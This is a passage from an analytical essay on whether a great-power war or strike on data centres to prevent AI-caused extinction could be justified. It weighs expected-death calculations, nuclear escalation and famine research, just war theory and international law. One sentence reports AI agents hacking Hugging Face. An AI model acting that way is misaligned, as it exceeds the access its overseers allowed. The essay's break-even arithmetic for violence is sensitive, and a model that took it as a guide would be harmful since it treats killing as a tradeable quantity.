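The estimate combines three shocks. The first is a shortage of chips, because Taiwan makes 62 per cent of the most advanced logic chips and Bloomberg assumes that China would stop exporting its own simpler ones. This cuts output of advanced electronics outside China by 75 per cent. The second is a disruption of trade. The United States and China stop trading completely, America's allies and China impose 50 per cent tariffs on each other, and ports across East Asia lose capacity. The third is financial, as investors become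 about as fearful as they were after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Some of these numbers are assumptions, including a 40 per cent fall in Taiwan's output, which Bloomberg bases on other modern wars. Stockpiles of chips could reduce the damage, but if every industry that needs chips stopped production, the world would lose over 15 per cent of its output. The estimate leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals, and Bloomberg warns that a collapse in AI investment could make the financial shock worse than it modelled.

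Bloomberg also assumes that neither country attacks the other's homeland. A war to stop AI would involve such attacks from the first day, because the main data centres are in the two homelands. It would therefore probably cost more than the war Bloomberg describes and be more likely to escalate.

Even so, a conventional war would do far less harm than human extinction. A war certain to kill exactly 100,000 people would be expected to save as many lives as it took if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 80,000. The fourth premise is easy to defend if the war stays small, but nobody who starts a war can be sure that it will.

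### How wars grow

Most wars are small, and a few are so large that they account for most of the deaths. González-Val (2014), in *War Size Distribution*, finds that a power law describes this pattern well. If *m* is the size of the smallest war in the data, the chance that a war kills at least *x* people is

(*m*/*x*)^*a*.

González-Val's estimates of *a* are all below 1. If *a* is 0.5, then out of 1,000 wars that each kill at least 1,000 people, about 100 kill at least 100,000 and about 10 kill at least 10 million. A war a hundred times as large is only ten times as rare, so the largest wars largely determine the average death toll. Someone who plans for a typical war will badly underestimate the expected number of deaths.

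The network scientist Aaron Clauset found an exponent close to 0.5 in a 2018 study of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He also calculated that the relative calm since 1945 would have to last at least another century before statisticians could distinguish it from chance.

In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller used the same pattern to estimate how deadly a war might become. According to his estimates, reported in Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war*, a war that has killed 1,000 fighters has about a 50 per cent chance of becoming as deadly for the combatants as the Iraq war of 1990, which killed at least 20,000. It has a 2 per cent chance of matching the First World War, and about a 1 per cent chance of being worse than any international war of the past two centuries.

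Braumoeller blames escalation on a series of decisions by people who do not want to stop fighting. A government that has lost 50,000 soldiers finds it harder to accept the terms it could have had at the start. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) uses data on how fighting changed within each war, and finds that civil wars tend to calm down once they become very large, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. Attempts to keep a war small can also enlarge it. According to Bloomberg, China might strike American bases near Taiwan to keep the United States out, which could bring in both the United States and Japan.

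Braumoeller's percentages are less certain than they look. A review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, calls his case that the distribution has not changed since 1816 "weak and confused". He found no significant difference between the periods before and after the Second World War, but with so few large wars he could easily have missed a real one. Other curves fit the wars since 1945 about as well as a power law, and they give very different odds for a war larger than any in that period.

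Past wars are an imperfect guide to how large a war between the United States and China would become. The two have more people, money and weapons than most countries that have fought each other, so their war could grow larger. But both also have nuclear weapons, which give their governments an unusually strong reason to stop early.

### The odds that a war turns nuclear

Experts do not agree on how likely a war between the United States and China would be to turn nuclear. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly only in small conflicts, such as the border clashes between China and the Soviet Union in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in those three conflicts, but even if each had carried a 20 per cent risk of nuclear use, the chance of all three ending without it would have been about 51 per cent.

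In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in 2024, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Forecasters with strong records on other questions gave about 1 per cent. Most of the futures they considered contain no great-power war, so the chance should be a good deal higher once such a war has begun.

War games show how a great-power war might turn nuclear, though not how often it would. CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a Taiwan war game with nuclear weapons 15 times and found the pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was close to failing. Escalation could also begin with a mistake. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American attack on conventional missiles might also destroy nuclear ones and look like an attempt to eliminate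 China's nuclear forces.

A war over AI would carry an added danger because the side willing to take more risk has an advantage in a crisis between nuclear powers, and governments that thought superintelligence would determine whether their state survived would take great risks. A figure of 20 per cent is therefore not unreasonably high, but no evidence rules out 5 or 50 per cent.

### Famine after a nuclear war

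The explosions alone could kill many millions of people. Estimates in the billions include deaths from what the fires might do to the climate. Soot from burning cities can block sunlight for years if it rises into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out.

In 2022, Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues estimated how nuclear war would affect the food supply. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports that they first modelled how the climate would change after each of six wars that produced different amounts of soot. Average surface temperatures fell by 1 to 16 °C in these simulations. The researchers then modelled how crops and fisheries would respond, and used United Nations data to work out how many calories people would have left.

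| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Fall in world calorie production |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest scenario | 5 | 7 per cent in the first five years |
| India and Pakistan, largest scenario | 47 | Up to 50 per cent |
| United States and Russia | 150 | 90 per cent after three to four years |

According to *Extinction of the human species*, Xia's results imply that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The 2 billion figure must come from the larger India–Pakistan scenarios, because a 7 per cent fall in calories would not starve a quarter of humanity.

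None of these scenarios is a war between the United States and China. China has far fewer warheads than Russia, so such a war would probably produce less than 150 million tonnes of soot. But American weapons alone could burn many large Chinese cities, and the result could resemble the worse India–Pakistan scenarios.

Xia and her colleagues assumed that all international food trade would stop. They allowed for some adaptation, such as people wasting less food and eating crops grown for fuel or animal feed. Deepak Ray, a food-security researcher who was not involved in the study, called it useful but said it relied on national crop figures, which hide large differences within each country.

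People might adapt much better than that. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn 2026) describes research finding that continued trade and rapid changes in food production could prevent many famine deaths, perhaps all of them. Farmers could move hardy crops to warmer places, and others could grow seaweed or make protein from microbes in tanks. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that such foods could provide a balanced diet even with 150 million tonnes of soot, though it notes uncertainty about how much industry and trade would survive.

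Jehn wrote the review with help from an organisation that works on these foods, but he acknowledges that the politics would be difficult. Export bans spread from country to country during the rice crisis of 2007–08, when the shortage was tiny by comparison. The world stores only enough food for about nine months. A great-power war would also wreck some of the countries best able to build the new food factories, and a shortage of fertiliser and pesticides would reduce harvests further. A death toll near zero is physically possible after such a war, but governments that had just failed to prevent the war would have to cooperate.

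### The dispute over soot

Scientists disagree about whether so much soot would rise. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two teams' studies of the same kind of war. A team from the National Center for Atmospheric Research and two universities concluded that it would cause a nuclear winter, while a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, concluded that it would not.

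They disagree about what would burn and how. Soot probably rises high enough only if separate fires merge into a firestorm that sends up a tall column of smoke. The Los Alamos team thinks this is unlikely in dense Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete. Critics reply that the team simulated a suburb with too little to burn, stopped the simulation after 40 minutes and left out moisture.

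The point about moisture is strong. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses in a rising plume, and this heat pushes the smoke higher. Tarshish and Romps (2022) find in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* that plumes need this heat to reach heights where soot alters the climate. A simulation of dry air will therefore underestimate how high the smoke goes. This weakens the Los Alamos result but does not show that a concrete city would produce a firestorm.

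Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists' views on nuclear winter have long differed by employer. Most university scientists expect severe cooling, while most scientists at weapons laboratories doubt it. Ross sides with the university scientists and argues that the laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps a nuclear first strike credible. Many university scientists have a motive too, because they believe their findings make a first strike less attractive.

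How easily others can check the work is a better guide to its reliability than motive, and both sides have weaknesses. Jehn reports that outsiders cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code, that the university results come from a small group of researchers, and that many of those results rely on the same underlying simulations. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), a study of skin and eye damage from sunlight after a nuclear war, still takes its climate data from earlier simulations of 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot.

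Congress asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the subject. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), sets out four scenarios, from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads. The committee did no modelling of its own, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well once they know how much soot is in the stratosphere, but that they understand fires and the reactions of societies much less well. It also found that the uncertainty grows at every step from explosion to famine.

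For that reason, the National Academies do not attach a death toll to any scenario. The committee noted that many earlier studies assumed far larger exchanges than today's arsenals allow, and thought it more plausible that a country would fire about half its weapons than all of them. At the study's launch, committee members asked researchers to focus more on the range of possible outcomes and less on the extremes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

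The Academies' caution is a reason to distrust any precise number, including 5 billion, but not a reason to ignore the famine. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people if the university scientists are right and 100 million if Los Alamos is. A reader who thinks the two are equally likely to be right would expect about 1.05 billion deaths, with 1 billion of those coming from the university scientists' estimate, even though it may be wrong.

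### Whether civilisation would recover

Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive. *Extinction of the human species* describes direct extinction from nuclear war as unlikely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of nuclear war destroying humanity's long-term potential this century at about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of AI doing so at about 1 in 10.

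Ord expects that some regions, such as New Zealand and south-eastern Australia, would escape most of the bombs and could still grow food. Xia's famine map also shows Australia with enough to eat in every scenario. If civilisation collapsed, Ord thinks the survivors could probably rebuild it. People developed farming and cities independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would start with tools, books and domesticated crops that those people lacked.

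Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 takes into account the chance that no nuclear war happens. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century is 10 per cent, his estimate implies that such a war would have about a 1 per cent chance of doing permanent damage on that scale.

Later writers mostly agree with him. Luisa Rodriguez examined the question in detail in 2020 and concluded that a collapse would be very unlikely to lead to extinction, even if it killed most people. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill also expects recovery, but he worries that survivors would find less coal near the surface than the first industrial societies did. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody can test them because no worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed.

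War can also do lasting harm without a collapse. Ord calls great-power war a "risk factor", something that makes other disasters more likely. He estimates that existential risk over the next hundred years would fall by about a tenth if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. Since he puts the total risk at about one in six, the possibility of such a war adds more than one percentage point, many times the 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war alone. He was not considering a war fought to stop AI, but his estimate includes the ways an ordinary war could make governments more reckless with dangerous technology.

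### The break-even point

All the inputs in this calculation are illustrative. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone and *r* the share of that risk that a war removes, so that *p* × *r* is the fall in risk that the first section wrote as *p* − *q*. With 8 billion people alive, the war saves

8 billion × *p* × *r*

lives in expectation. If it has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a nuclear exchange that kills 2 billion people, it costs 400 million lives in expectation. The war breaks even when *p* × *r* is 5 per cent.

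| *p* | *r* | Expected lives saved from AI | Net result after 400 million war deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 80 million | 320 million more deaths |
| 50% | 10% | 400 million | Break-even |
| 90% | 50% | 3.6 billion | 3.2 billion fewer deaths |
| 50% | −10% | −400 million | 800 million more deaths |

Someone who thinks AI has less than a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone cannot justify the war this way, even if it would remove the whole risk. If they put the chance at 10 per cent, the war would have to remove at least half of the risk. This is why Yudkowsky, who considers extinction close to certain, can accept dangers that look absurd to people who also worry about AI but think extinction is less likely.

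The last row of the table matters because *r* may be negative. War could lead governments to pool their chips in a single project and cut back on safety research, and the evidence on the effects of war does not show whether it would raise or lower the risk of an AI catastrophe overall. If war raised that risk, the additional expected deaths from AI would come on top of the deaths in the war itself.

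The break-even point also moves a long way with the assumptions about the war.

| Chance of a nuclear exchange | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Break-even *p* × *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 million | 10 million | 0.125% |
| 20% | 2 billion | 400 million | 5% |
| 50% | 5 billion | 2.5 billion | About 31% |

The bottom figure is 250 times the top one, and the evidence on escalation and soot does not rule out either. Some of the risk would exist even without the war. If there is a 5 per cent chance of the same nuclear exchange in peacetime, fighting adds only 15 percentage points to the risk, and the break-even point falls from 5 per cent to 3.75 per cent.

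Counting only lives also leaves out the value of delay. Suppose superintelligence is two years away and has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that people would otherwise live another 40 years on average. A war that delays it by three years, without making it any safer, gives each survivor an extra year and a half in expectation, or about 11 billion years in total. The 400 million expected war deaths remove about 8 billion years, since those people already had a 50 per cent chance of dying in two years. On these numbers, the delay alone adds more years of life than the war deaths remove. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent instead, the delay adds about 2 billion years and the deaths remove over 14 billion. Neither calculation includes the suffering during the war and its aftermath.

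The result changes again if future generations count. Extinction would prevent everyone who might otherwise have lived later, and Ord thinks they could vastly outnumber the people alive today. A nuclear war would prevent most of those lives only if civilisation never recovered. Let *k* be the chance of that after a nuclear exchange. If the future population is large enough, present deaths hardly affect the sum, and the war comes out ahead when

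*p* × *r* > 20% × *k*.

With *k* at 1 per cent, the break-even point falls from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A war with *p* and *r* both at 10 per cent, which killed 320 million more people than it saved in the first table, now looks clearly worthwhile. But the same reasoning also gives more weight to any harm the war does to AI safety. If *p* is 50 per cent and the war raises it by a hundredth, to 50.5 per cent, the chance of losing the whole future rises by half a percentage point, more than twice the danger from the nuclear exchange itself. Whether it is permissible to start a war on the basis of this calculation is a separate moral question. Anyone who relies on it and gives future people this much weight most needs to know whether *r* is positive, which is harder to establish than the number of people a war would kill.

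## Whether such a war could be just

The fifth premise is that starting a war over AI would be permissible. A war can save more lives than it takes and still be wrong to start, because many of the people it kills have done nothing that makes them fair targets. Several leading philosophers of war would allow a preventive attack in rare cases. Their conditions are very hard for a great-power war to meet, but easier for a limited strike on a project likely to cause human extinction.

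### The six conditions

Just war theory is the body of moral thought on when states may begin a war and how they may fight it. The usual version sets six conditions for beginning a war, all of which must be met. The table applies these conditions to an American strike on a Chinese AI project.

| Condition | What it requires | Strike to prevent loss of control | Strike to prevent Chinese dominance |
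|---|---|---|---|
| Just cause | A wrong grave enough to justify killing, above all aggression | Extinction is grave enough, but nobody intends it | A plan to conquer or coerce would count, but growing stronger would not |
| Legitimate authority | A decision by someone entitled to make it | Everyone is in danger, so one government has a weak claim to decide alone | A government may decide how to defend its own country |
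| Right intention | Fighting for the just cause and not for some other gain | Doubtful if the attacker keeps building the same technology | Doubtful if the attacker wants dominance for itself |
| Last resort | No reasonable peaceful means is left | The attacker must have offered to limit its own projects too | The attacker must have tried mutual limits and protecting itself |
| Prospect of success | A reasonable chance of achieving the aim | A delay helps only if people use it to make AI safe | A delay might be enough to stay ahead |
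| Proportionality | Harm no greater than the good the war can be expected to achieve | Possible if catastrophe is likely and war would remove much of the risk | Much harder, because most people would survive |

Outsiders could check right intention fairly easily. If the United States said it had bombed a Chinese data centre because superintelligence might escape human control, but let American companies keep developing it, few people would believe the stated reason. American companies do not know how to control a superintelligence either, though the government could argue that they are more careful.

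Under the principle of last resort, a government may skip alternatives to war that would obviously fail or take too long. But verified limits on both countries' AI projects are an obvious option, and a government that has never offered to halt its own work can hardly say that diplomacy has failed.

Any assessment of proportionality has to count deaths from retaliation. Some philosophers would give these deaths less weight because another government would choose to fire the missiles. But an American president who ignored them would be ignoring most of the harm the decision to go to war might cause.

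### What the law permits

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can authorise force against a threat to peace.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 51 lets a state strike before it is attacked. Those who think it does usually rely on the *Caroline* case. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that such a raid could be justified only by a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An AI system hours away from launching an attack might meet that standard, but a training run that might produce a dangerous system in two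 years falls far short of it.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, treats it as uncontroversial that preventive war is illegal. The Security Council can probably make an exception. Most authorities read the law that way, as do Buchanan and Keohane in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council is very unlikely to authorise a strike on an American or Chinese project. Buchanan and Keohane quote the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit. He thought it safer for the Council to stop working when the great powers were in sharp conflict.

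A treaty on AI would not change this. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, states' duties under the Charter override their duties under other treaties, so MIRI's draft agreement could not make it lawful to bomb a state that never joined. Members could consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, which would strengthen the attackers' legal position, at least until the target withdrew its consent.

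An illegal act can still be right. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, but McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that the raid was legitimate.

### Whether a danger can be imminent years in advance

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer proposes a looser test than Webster's. A state may strike first if it faces a "sufficient threat". The enemy must clearly intend to do harm and be actively preparing to do it, and waiting must greatly increase the danger. Walzer thinks Israel met this test when it attacked Egypt in 1967. He rejects wars fought only to preserve a balance of power, because the balance is always shifting and there would always be another such war to fight.

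A Chinese plan to subjugate the United States with AI could meet Walzer's test, but progress in AI alone could not. The risk of losing control of AI would also fail the test, however high it was, because the developers do not intend to harm anyone.

A defender of an early strike can reply that intent matters mainly as evidence that harm is coming. McMahan takes this argument seriously. He points out that all self-defence is against future harm, and that even someone in the middle of an attack may change his mind or prove incompetent. He imagines a patient who will be completely paralysed in about a week. An old enemy has promised to kill the patient then and has written out the plan in a diary. The police do not believe the story, and the patient has nowhere to hide. If killing the enemy first is the only way to survive, McMahan thinks it is permissible, even though the attack is still days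 away.

The last chance to stop a superintelligence from endangering the whole world could come while it was still unfinished and harmless. If so, a government that waited until the danger was imminent in Webster's sense would have waited too long.

The comparison is weakest on evidence. The patient has heard the threat and read the diary, while people who fear losing control of AI have theoretical arguments and some worrying behaviour by existing systems, and informed people disagree about how much either proves. Randall Dipert, a philosopher who defends preventive war in rare cases, thinks most intuitions against it come from doubts about what anyone can know. Waiting may reduce those doubts but also make the danger harder to stop. Buchanan and Keohane note that Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but that stopping it would have been easier in 1936.

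A simple model shows when waiting makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that a project would end in catastrophe, *L* the loss if it did, and *W* the cost of a strike. A strike works with probability *e*₁ now and *e*₂ later. Suppose that by waiting the government would learn whether the danger is real, and that it would then strike only if it was. Striking now is worth *p* × *e*₁ × *L* − *W*, and waiting is worth *p* × (*e*₂ × *L* − *W*). Waiting is therefore better if

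*e*₂ > *e*₁ − ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*W*/*L*).

If *p* is 30 per cent, *e*₁ is 80 per cent and a strike costs 5 per cent as much as the catastrophe, waiting is better as long as a later strike would have more than about a 68 per cent chance of working. If that chance would be only 20 per cent, striking now is better.

A threat can count as imminent even if the harm is years away. But a government considering war needs evidence that the danger is real as well as that time is running out. German generals in 1914 and Japanese leaders in 1941 were sure that time was running out for them, but that certainty did not make their wars just.

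### Killing people who have done no wrong

McMahan's deeper concern is the people an attacker would kill. He calls people "liable" to attack if their actions have forfeited their right not to be attacked. Necessary and proportionate force against a liable person wrongs nobody. An attacker can justify killing anyone else only as the lesser evil, and even then the killing wrongs the victim.

He illustrates this with a five-year-old boy whose genes make him more than 99 per cent likely to become a serial killer. It might be permissible to lock the boy away, but he has done nothing wrong, so his jailers would owe him as normal and happy a life as they could provide. Soldiers in their barracks before a preventive war are in much the same position. They may know nothing of their leaders' plans, and some will leave the army before those plans are carried out. Volunteers may share some responsibility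 because they chose to enlist, but McMahan thinks unmobilised conscripts bear very little.

AI engineers are harder to classify. In one respect they have a weaker claim to protection than those soldiers, because they are already building the dangerous system and many of them know the warnings. McMahan argues in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack* that someone who is only considering a murder can be liable if this raises the victim's risk of death to 10 per cent and there will be no later chance to intervene. An engineer who thinks a project has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is helping to impose a risk of that size on billions of people. Good intentions do not fully protect the engineer either. McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that a careful driver whose car veers towards a pedestrian through bad luck can be liable to defensive force, because he chose to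 do something he knew carried a risk.

But an engineer is in the same danger as everyone else, and may believe the project is safe or be working to make it safe. One engineer's contribution is also small, and the company could hire a replacement. A missile that hit a data centre would also kill technicians, guards and cleaners, who bear almost no responsibility.

Walzer thinks an army may attack munitions workers in the factory, where they make what soldiers need to fight, but not at home. By analogy, an attacker may bomb a data centre but not the flats where researchers live. This compromise is reasonable, but it limits what a strike can achieve, because the surviving researchers would know how to start again.

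An attacker can also try to strike an empty building. Israel bombed Osirak on a Sunday, when the French engineers were supposed to be away. The raid did cause casualties, contrary to what McMahan says, but it killed far fewer people than a war would have. A few hours' warning might save nearly everyone in a data centre, but it would give the developer time to copy its model to another site.

If the strike led to a nuclear war, most of the dead would have had nothing to do with AI, so the attacker could defend the decision only as the lesser evil. McMahan thinks this defence requires the attack to save more innocent people than it kills, and substantially more if it kills them deliberately. Because the future harm is also uncertain and the harm of a war is close to certain, he concludes that only "near-apocalyptic" dangers could be large enough to justify the attack. Human extinction caused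 by AI is one of the few that might be. A rival's dominance probably isn't, unless the rival meant to kill or enslave people on a huge scale.

How much larger the benefit must be is a matter of judgement. Suppose a war had to save five people for every one it killed. In the earlier break-even calculation, which assumed a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange, the war would then have to lower the chance of extinction by 25 percentage points instead of 5. That would be half the total risk if the chance of extinction were 50 per cent.

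A defender of war can reasonably reply that those who would die in it are also in danger from AI, so they may have reason to want it fought. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, and that a war would halve this but carry a 20 per cent chance of destroying a particular city. A resident's risk of death would be about 40 per cent with the war and 50 per cent without it. If the war removed only a tenth of the danger from AI, however, the resident's risk would be 56 per cent with the war. People far from any target would gain more and risk less. But even residents who have reason to agree to the war may not have agreed. McMahan accepts that consent can help to justify a killing, but it has to be free, and a resident who rejects the attacker's estimates has not given it.

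### Whether the same rule would permit a Chinese strike

Anyone who justifies an American attack has to consider whether the same argument would justify a Chinese one. McMahan makes this point about Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration argued that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and a habit of threatening the United States. Critics answered that much the same was true of the United States, but nobody in the administration thought this gave Iraq a right to attack.

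With AI the problem is worse, because the United States is ahead. If a state may attack a rival that is about to gain a decisive advantage, China has a stronger case for attacking today than the United States does. A rule that allowed attacks on projects that could escape human control would also cover American companies, including OpenAI, whose agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

An American might reply that Chinese dominance would be worse than American dominance because China's government is authoritarian. McMahan agrees that only a threat of injustice could justify preventive war. But he observes that people in most countries think the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just, so governments would regularly misapply even a good rule.

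In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban also worries about how states would use such a rule. He argues against a general licence for preventive war because it would make wars too frequent and too routine. Drawing on Luban, McMahan explains that this would happen partly because states would have more reason to strike first if they expected their rivals to use the licence. An American doctrine of bombing foreign AI projects would therefore put China on its guard long before the United States used it.

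Luban would still allow preventive war against a serious threat from a rogue state, meaning roughly a militaristic state with a record of violence and a growing ability to attack. He excludes threats to a country's economic interests, and threats whose gravity does not depend on the target's deliberate actions. The second exclusion seems to rule out most strikes to prevent loss of control, because a government that deliberately builds a superintelligence does not deliberately let it escape. A defender of such strikes could answer, as Bostrom did about nanotechnology, that going ahead with something that endangers everyone is aggression. That answer would be more convincing if other governments had already presented their evidence, offered to stop their own projects and been refused.

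Buchanan and Keohane try to solve the problem with institutions. A state that wanted to use force preventively would first sign a contract with a diverse group of states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to an impartial review after the attack. If the reviewers found that it had misjudged the threat or used too much force, it would face sanctions. States that had opposed a justified attack would also face sanctions. A powerful state could put money in escrow beforehand so that it couldn't later refuse to pay compensation. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have similar checks.

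This would discourage the kind of exaggeration that preceded the Iraq war. But reviewers of a strike on an AI project would have a much harder job than the inspectors who searched Iraq for weapons. They could study any surviving training records but could not establish whether the finished system would have escaped control. If some states blocked an attack and human extinction followed, no one would be left to punish them. China would also have little reason to respect the judgement of a coalition of democracies that excluded it.

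In a later article, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane explore a different arrangement, in which states agree in advance to let others intervene on their territory. This is closer to what an AI treaty would need. The United States and China would each accept that the other could act against an illegal project on its soil, so neither would claim a right that it denied to its rival. But if they were willing to sign such a treaty, they would probably have little need for a war with each other.

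### Supreme emergency

Even in a just war, armies may not normally attack civilians on purpose. Walzer allows an exception in what he calls a supreme emergency, when the danger is both imminent and unusually horrifying. He thinks the threat of a Nazi victory may have justified the British bombing of German cities when Britain stood almost alone and had no other way to hit back. He thinks the bombing was no longer justified once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and there were other ways to win. He rejects the same defense of Hiroshima because he regards Japan's conquests as a more ordinary kind of aggression.

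Human extinction is surely horrifying enough to qualify if the destruction of a single community is. Chinese dominance would qualify only if it threatened something like mass murder or permanent enslavement, and the loss of America's position in the world would not be enough.

Imminence is a bigger obstacle, because the exception was meant for a short crisis. Walzer saw this difficulty with nuclear weapons, which he thought had made supreme emergency permanent. People might be able to build dangerous AI for as long as they have advanced chips. If the exception applied for that long, it would in effect abolish the ban on killing civilians.

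The supreme emergency exception is also of limited use to most people who favour force. It relaxes the rule against attacking civilians, but does not give a state a just cause for starting a war. A state can bomb a data centre without aiming at civilians. It would need the exception to bomb a city or attack researchers in their homes, but none of the best-known proposals recommends either.

### Häggström's doomsday weapon

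The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström tests arguments from enormous stakes with a thought experiment in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. A comment on the forum post *Is existential risk a useless category?* reproduces the passage. The head of the CIA tells the American president there is credible evidence that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and means to wipe out humanity. The lunatic has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström writes that a president who took one of Bostrom's arguments to heart might conclude that it was worth killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

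The argument depends on how many people could live in the future. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review of the book, reports Bostrom's figure of at least 10¹⁶ future people. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them is equivalent to 10 billion deaths, about 120 times the population of Germany. If only the 8 billion people alive today are counted, the same chance is equivalent to 8,000 deaths, far fewer than the roughly 84 million the bombing would kill.

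Häggström offers the bombing example as a warning, not a recommendation. He broadly agrees that the long-term future matters, as a commenter on the forum post *Phil Torres’ article* notes. He first points out that destroying Germany might raise the risk of a global nuclear war by more than one in a million. But he doubts that leaders can be trusted to notice this, and he ultimately rejects the calculation itself because, whatever the future is worth, "there are things that you simply cannot do".

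Debunking Denialism objects that Häggström still relies on a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Häggström replies that a risk can be unknown without being small. That is a fair defence of taking AI risk seriously, but it does not justify a war on the basis of a tiny chance of saving a vast future. A classic objection to Pascal is that some other god might punish the believer. Similarly, a war might ruin the future instead of saving it, and if both chances are tiny and only guessed at, the size of the future gives no reason to prefer war.

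Longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, have several replies. *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"*, another forum post, argues that the example is a familiar problem for consequentialism, the view that only results determine whether an act is right. Longtermists do not have to be consequentialists. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that other moral theories should also give the far future great weight, but it applies this to choices that break no serious moral constraint, such as how to spend money. Killing millions of people would break such a constraint, so a longtermist can work to reduce the risk of extinction and still refuse to bomb Germany.

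The forum post also replies that the real probabilities are not tiny. It cites Ord's one-in-six estimate of total existential risk and suggests that good policies might reduce it by 1 to 10 per cent. These figures answer the comparison to Pascal, but they also strengthen the case for violence. If the lunatic had a one-in-ten chance of success, he would kill 800 million people on average, even without counting future generations. The bombing would break even if his chance were about 1 per cent, still without counting future generations.

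Many people would still refuse to bomb if the lunatic had a one in ten chance of succeeding. Fewer would refuse if he were certain to succeed, because the Germans would die either way and the bombing could save everyone else. Häggström's rule would forbid the bombing even then, which is hard to accept. McMahan's view would allow it if the lunatic's chance of success were high enough, but he does not say how high, and any exact figure would look arbitrary.

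A strike on a data centre is easier to justify, because the attacker knows where the building is and does not need to kill the people in it. The president's choice becomes more like Häggström's if the target country has nuclear weapons. Even then, the president would not be aiming at the people killed in retaliation, and another government would have to decide to kill them. These differences matter morally, but less so the more confidently the president expects the retaliation.

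## The ethics and effects of arguing for war

The sixth premise is that arguing for war in public does more good than harm. It needs a separate test because urging an act can be wrong even when the act is right, and vice versa.

Suppose the police would be justified in storming a building where gunmen are holding hostages. A newspaper that calls for an assault on its front page that morning still warns the gunmen and may get the hostages killed. Now suppose a ministry holds a closed exercise on whether to bomb a foreign laboratory, and asks one official to argue for bombing so that the others can look for flaws in her case. She is right to argue as well as she can, even if bombing the laboratory is a terrible idea.

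None of the best-known proposals for using force against AI projects recommends a war between great powers, so the evidence about how people react comes from milder proposals, mainly Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article and Stokes's 2026 report. An open call for war would probably provoke stronger reactions.

### The case for speaking openly

Yudkowsky defended his article on Twitter, in replies that the forum comment *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces. He appealed to two writers he admired when he was young. George Orwell thought totalitarian governments won support for mass killing by describing it in vague phrases. Robert Heinlein thought citizens who carried no gun should not feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who carried guns for them. Following them, Yudkowsky said that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war, and that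 someone who asks the public to support a ban on superintelligence without saying so is hiding part of what the ban may involve.

That is a good reason to be open about the use of force in a plan that depends on it. Even some people outside Yudkowsky's camp respected him for being open about it. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, said he looked down on people who predicted doom but would not say such things outright.

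A threat must also be public, or at least known to its target, to deter anyone. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* gives two examples of wars that began because a leader misjudged what others would fight for. On one account, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook British diplomats' polite language for weakness. Saddam Hussein seems to have made a similar mistake about the United States before he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

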